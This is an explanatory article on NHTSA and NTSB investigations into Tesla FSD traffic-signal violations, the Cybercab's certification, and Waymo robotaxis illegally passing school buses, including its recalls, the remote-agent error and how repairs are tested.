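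The counts don't give a failure rate. Many owners never file a complaint, and an attentive driver may stop an error before it becomes a violation, but some owners may be wrong about what the software did. In a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked how many miles customers had driven each month with FSD switched on, which would help turn the counts into rates. By then it had 14 crash reports, 4 media reports and 62 complaints, up from 44 complaints eight weeks earlier. Publicity about the investigation may explain part of the increase.

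Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). The company maintains that FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires a fully attentive driver at all times. NHTSA agrees that the driver remains responsible for obeying the law, but it is investigating whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no real chance to step in.

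If a Tesla that has stopped at a red light sets off again at 2 m/s², it travels 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three, by which time it may be in the path of crossing traffic. An attentive driver could still brake in time, but would first have to notice that the car should not be moving. According to some complaints, FSD gave no warning. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every warning that FSD gives before an action that may break a traffic law. Such warnings have an inherent limit, because software that mistakes a red light for a green one would not detect anything to warn about. If it detected the red light correctly, it could stay stopped instead of giving a warning.

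NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, and it was still at that stage in December 2025. The agency had not found a defect or asked for a recall. It asked Tesla whether the company planned to file a recall for each relevant software change and, if not, why. NHTSA has also upgraded a separate investigation, opened in October 2024, to an engineering analysis, the next stage. That investigation concerns how FSD performs in reduced visibility, not whether it obeys traffic signals.

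### What a log can reveal about an end-to-end driver

For every crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to report how the software had classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was correct, whether it disagreed with the map, and what the software planned to do. Tesla also had to say whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

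In a car with separate perception and planning, these answers would make the fault much easier to locate. A log that showed a green light when the real light was red would point to perception, and one that correctly showed red would point to the planning code. A correct log is harder to interpret with an end-to-end network, because the network can detect an obstacle and still plan a path through it, as Nvidia's driving model did. Similarly, if a Tesla's display showed the correct signal, that would prove that some part of the software had recognised the light, but not that the planned path depended on it.

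Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. With help from the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there, but did not say how.

If Tesla corrected a map or other information specific to Joppa, the change would probably have little effect elsewhere, and similar junctions could still cause the same error. If Tesla retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, the car might improve at similar junctions but could also behave differently at unrelated ones. A hundred correct stops in Joppa would not show which repair Tesla had made. Engineers would have to test other junctions with a similar layout and many with a different one.

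### The Cybercab inquiry

In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complies with federal vehicle standards. The investigation is not about how well the car drives. It began a day after Tesla started offering rides in Austin, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), an Associated Press report.

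American manufacturers normally self-certify that their vehicles meet these standards. Stan (2026) explains in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla did this for up to 1,000 Cybercabs without asking for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked for one for its own car without a steering wheel and received approval in July. The dispute is therefore about whether manufacturers can self-certify a vehicle that lacks controls the standards specify. Neither outcome would show whether Tesla's driving policy is safe.

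### Which parts of Waymo's driver are learned

Waymo also uses a jointly trained network, along with a separate layer that checks each proposed path against traffic laws. Waymo has called this layer "AI-based", so it may not consist of written rules.

The school-bus case involves two other parts of the software. One keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) doesn't specify whether either part is a trained network or written code. It also doesn't mention the layer that checks paths against traffic laws, so it is unclear why that layer did not stop the cars.

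### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi with no safety driver stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, turned across the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the bus's left.

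NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October on the basis of this one incident. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged, correctly, that similar incidents had very likely already happened. The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

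Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Earlier software also had features for priority vehicles, but they had not caused this problem. The August release changed the prediction method, and the software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

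Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, and its engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The correction reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and said that no collisions had resulted from it.

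The district was alarmed that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo was still rolling out the update to its fleet until 17 November, so these five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed and stronger evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña,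 said that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

### Violations after the fix

Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin by 1 December, a district spokesperson said in a CBS News report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. The district had confirmed 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

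So the district's total rose by five in the eight weeks after its letter. Thanksgiving and Christmas probably left about five weeks of school in that period, which makes roughly one violation a week, compared with 1.5 before. But the numbers are small. If the true rate had stayed at 1.5 a week, there would have been about a 24% chance of five or fewer violations in five weeks. The Austin counts show that the problem continued, but not whether it became less common.

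One later case differs from the fault Waymo described in its recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January. A Waymo car without passengers, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

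Waymo's car behaved correctly until an agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it still has to explain why the car needed the agent's help, what the agent could see and why the agent answered incorrectly. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. They could have made the agent's mistake more likely, but the NTSB doesn't say so.

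The Austin district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, and officials say the vast majority involve human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so this doesn't show that Waymo's cars were safer around buses. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each of its vehicles. The same request, sent a month before the Oltorf Street incident, also covered the part remote agents play when a car decides whether to pass a bus.

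The NTSB began its own investigation on 23 January 2026. On the same day, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. No school bus was involved in that crash, which NHTSA is investigating separately.

### The query into whether the repair worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the query covers 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that this is almost three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025,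 when Waymo had finished updating the cars. The query will also examine what caused these later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The post adds that a query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but is not a finding that the repair failed.

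The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and almost 51 weeks passed between the update and the query. If 20 incidents happened in the first period and 30 in the second, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to about 0.6. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because Waymo's fleet was covering more miles by 2026.

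If the violations ended in mid-March, as Waymo's reply suggests, the 30 incidents would have happened within about 17 weeks, or 1.8 a week. The November update would then have achieved little, and the real improvement would have come from something Waymo did later. However, an absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations. Someone has to record a violation and issue a ticket, and few school buses are on the road in summer. NHTSA has the dates needed to determine which account is closer to the truth.

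### Changing a rule and retraining a network

Waymo says its remedy was to change a priority, so that its cars no longer put moving out of another vehicle's way ahead of waiting for a school bus that has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This resembles swapping two ranked rules in nuTonomy's rulebook. Waymo doesn't say that it made the change by editing a rule, but if it did, the edit would be fairly simple to test.

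Engineers could run the old and new software on a million recorded moments and compare the planned paths. Changing the ranking can alter the plan only where both rules apply, which might be a few hundred moments, and a person could review each one. The engineers would then run those scenes as closed-loop tests, because a car that stays behind a bus meets different traffic afterwards than one that drives on.

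If the engineers instead retrained a network on more recordings of school buses, the training could adjust any of its millions of numbers, and the planned path might change slightly in nearly all of the million moments. Most changes would be harmless, such as a hundredth of a degree in steering angle, but nobody could check them all by eye. Some small changes also grow once the car acts on its own plan. The engineers would therefore have to repeat closed-loop tests of every kind of situation the car is supposed to handle.

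Engineers need about 3,000 independent tests of one situation without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic RAND applied to test miles. Testing 200 kinds of situation this way takes 600,000 tests after every retraining, and they cover only situations that somebody thought to include. Simulators make this many tests practical, but the reliability of the results depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

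The school-bus case supports part of the argument for explicit rules. Within weeks of the first known event, Waymo identified the features that made the car move off, the software release that triggered them and the calculation that went wrong. Tesla may be able to do the same for a red-light violation, but its driving system has no separate planning code, so its engineers have fewer components to inspect.

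The same case shows that a rule can stop working even if nobody changes it. Waymo attributed the fault to a change in its prediction method, which caused previously harmless features for priority vehicles to send cars past school buses. A test of only the changed component might have found that its predictions were more accurate on average. To find the fault, engineers would have had to test every part of the software that uses those predictions, including in scenes with a stopped school bus. Even a system with separate, readable parts needs broad retesting when one part supplies information to many others.

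Even a correct, short and easily inspected rule, such as "stay stopped while a school bus has its signals on", has no effect if the software wrongly concludes that the signals are off. On Oltorf Street, the car asked a human agent whether the signals were on, and the agent wrongly answered "No". Giving the rule higher priority would not have helped if the car treated that answer as final. A more cautious design could have required a second agent to confirm a "No", or kept the car stopped as long as its own cameras showed an extended stop arm. Either change would sometimes hold up traffic behind a car that had stopped for a parked bus with its signals off.

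A retrained network could in principle cope better with such a scene, because it can learn from many clues at once, including children on the pavement, the position of the bus and the time of day. But it could also learn that passing the bus is normal from recordings like the one on Oltorf Street, where five other vehicles drove past. Companies that train on human driving therefore have to filter out such examples.

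Tesla's frequent software updates make it harder to tell from reports whether a repair worked. A complaint filed in October may concern software that the car no longer runs. NHTSA therefore asked for the FSD version in every incident, every relevant change that Tesla had made or planned within 120 days, and evidence that each change reduced violations. A fall in complaints after an update would not be enough to show that it worked, since owners might have used FSD less or stopped complaining.

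### Limiting where the car drives

A company can also keep its cars out of situations they handle badly while it works on a repair. Waymo did this twice in 2026. One recall addressed software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Before it had a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. Another recall addressed cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid the zones, NHTSA reported.

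Such limits on where a car drives are easy to verify, whether its driving policy is learned or written as explicit rules. A car that stays off freeways can't drive into a freeway construction zone, even if engineers don't know why it did so before. Flooded roads are harder to exclude, because the limit works only if the forecast and the map are right. The limits also make the service less useful, and passengers may end up in cars with human drivers instead.

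The Austin school district had asked for such a limit, and Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides when children were arriving or leaving. If Waymo had agreed in November 2025, the Oltorf Street car would not have been on the road at 7:55 am, and Waymo's cars could not have passed a school bus during school arrival and departure hours, whether because of the priority features, the prediction method or a remote agent's mistake.
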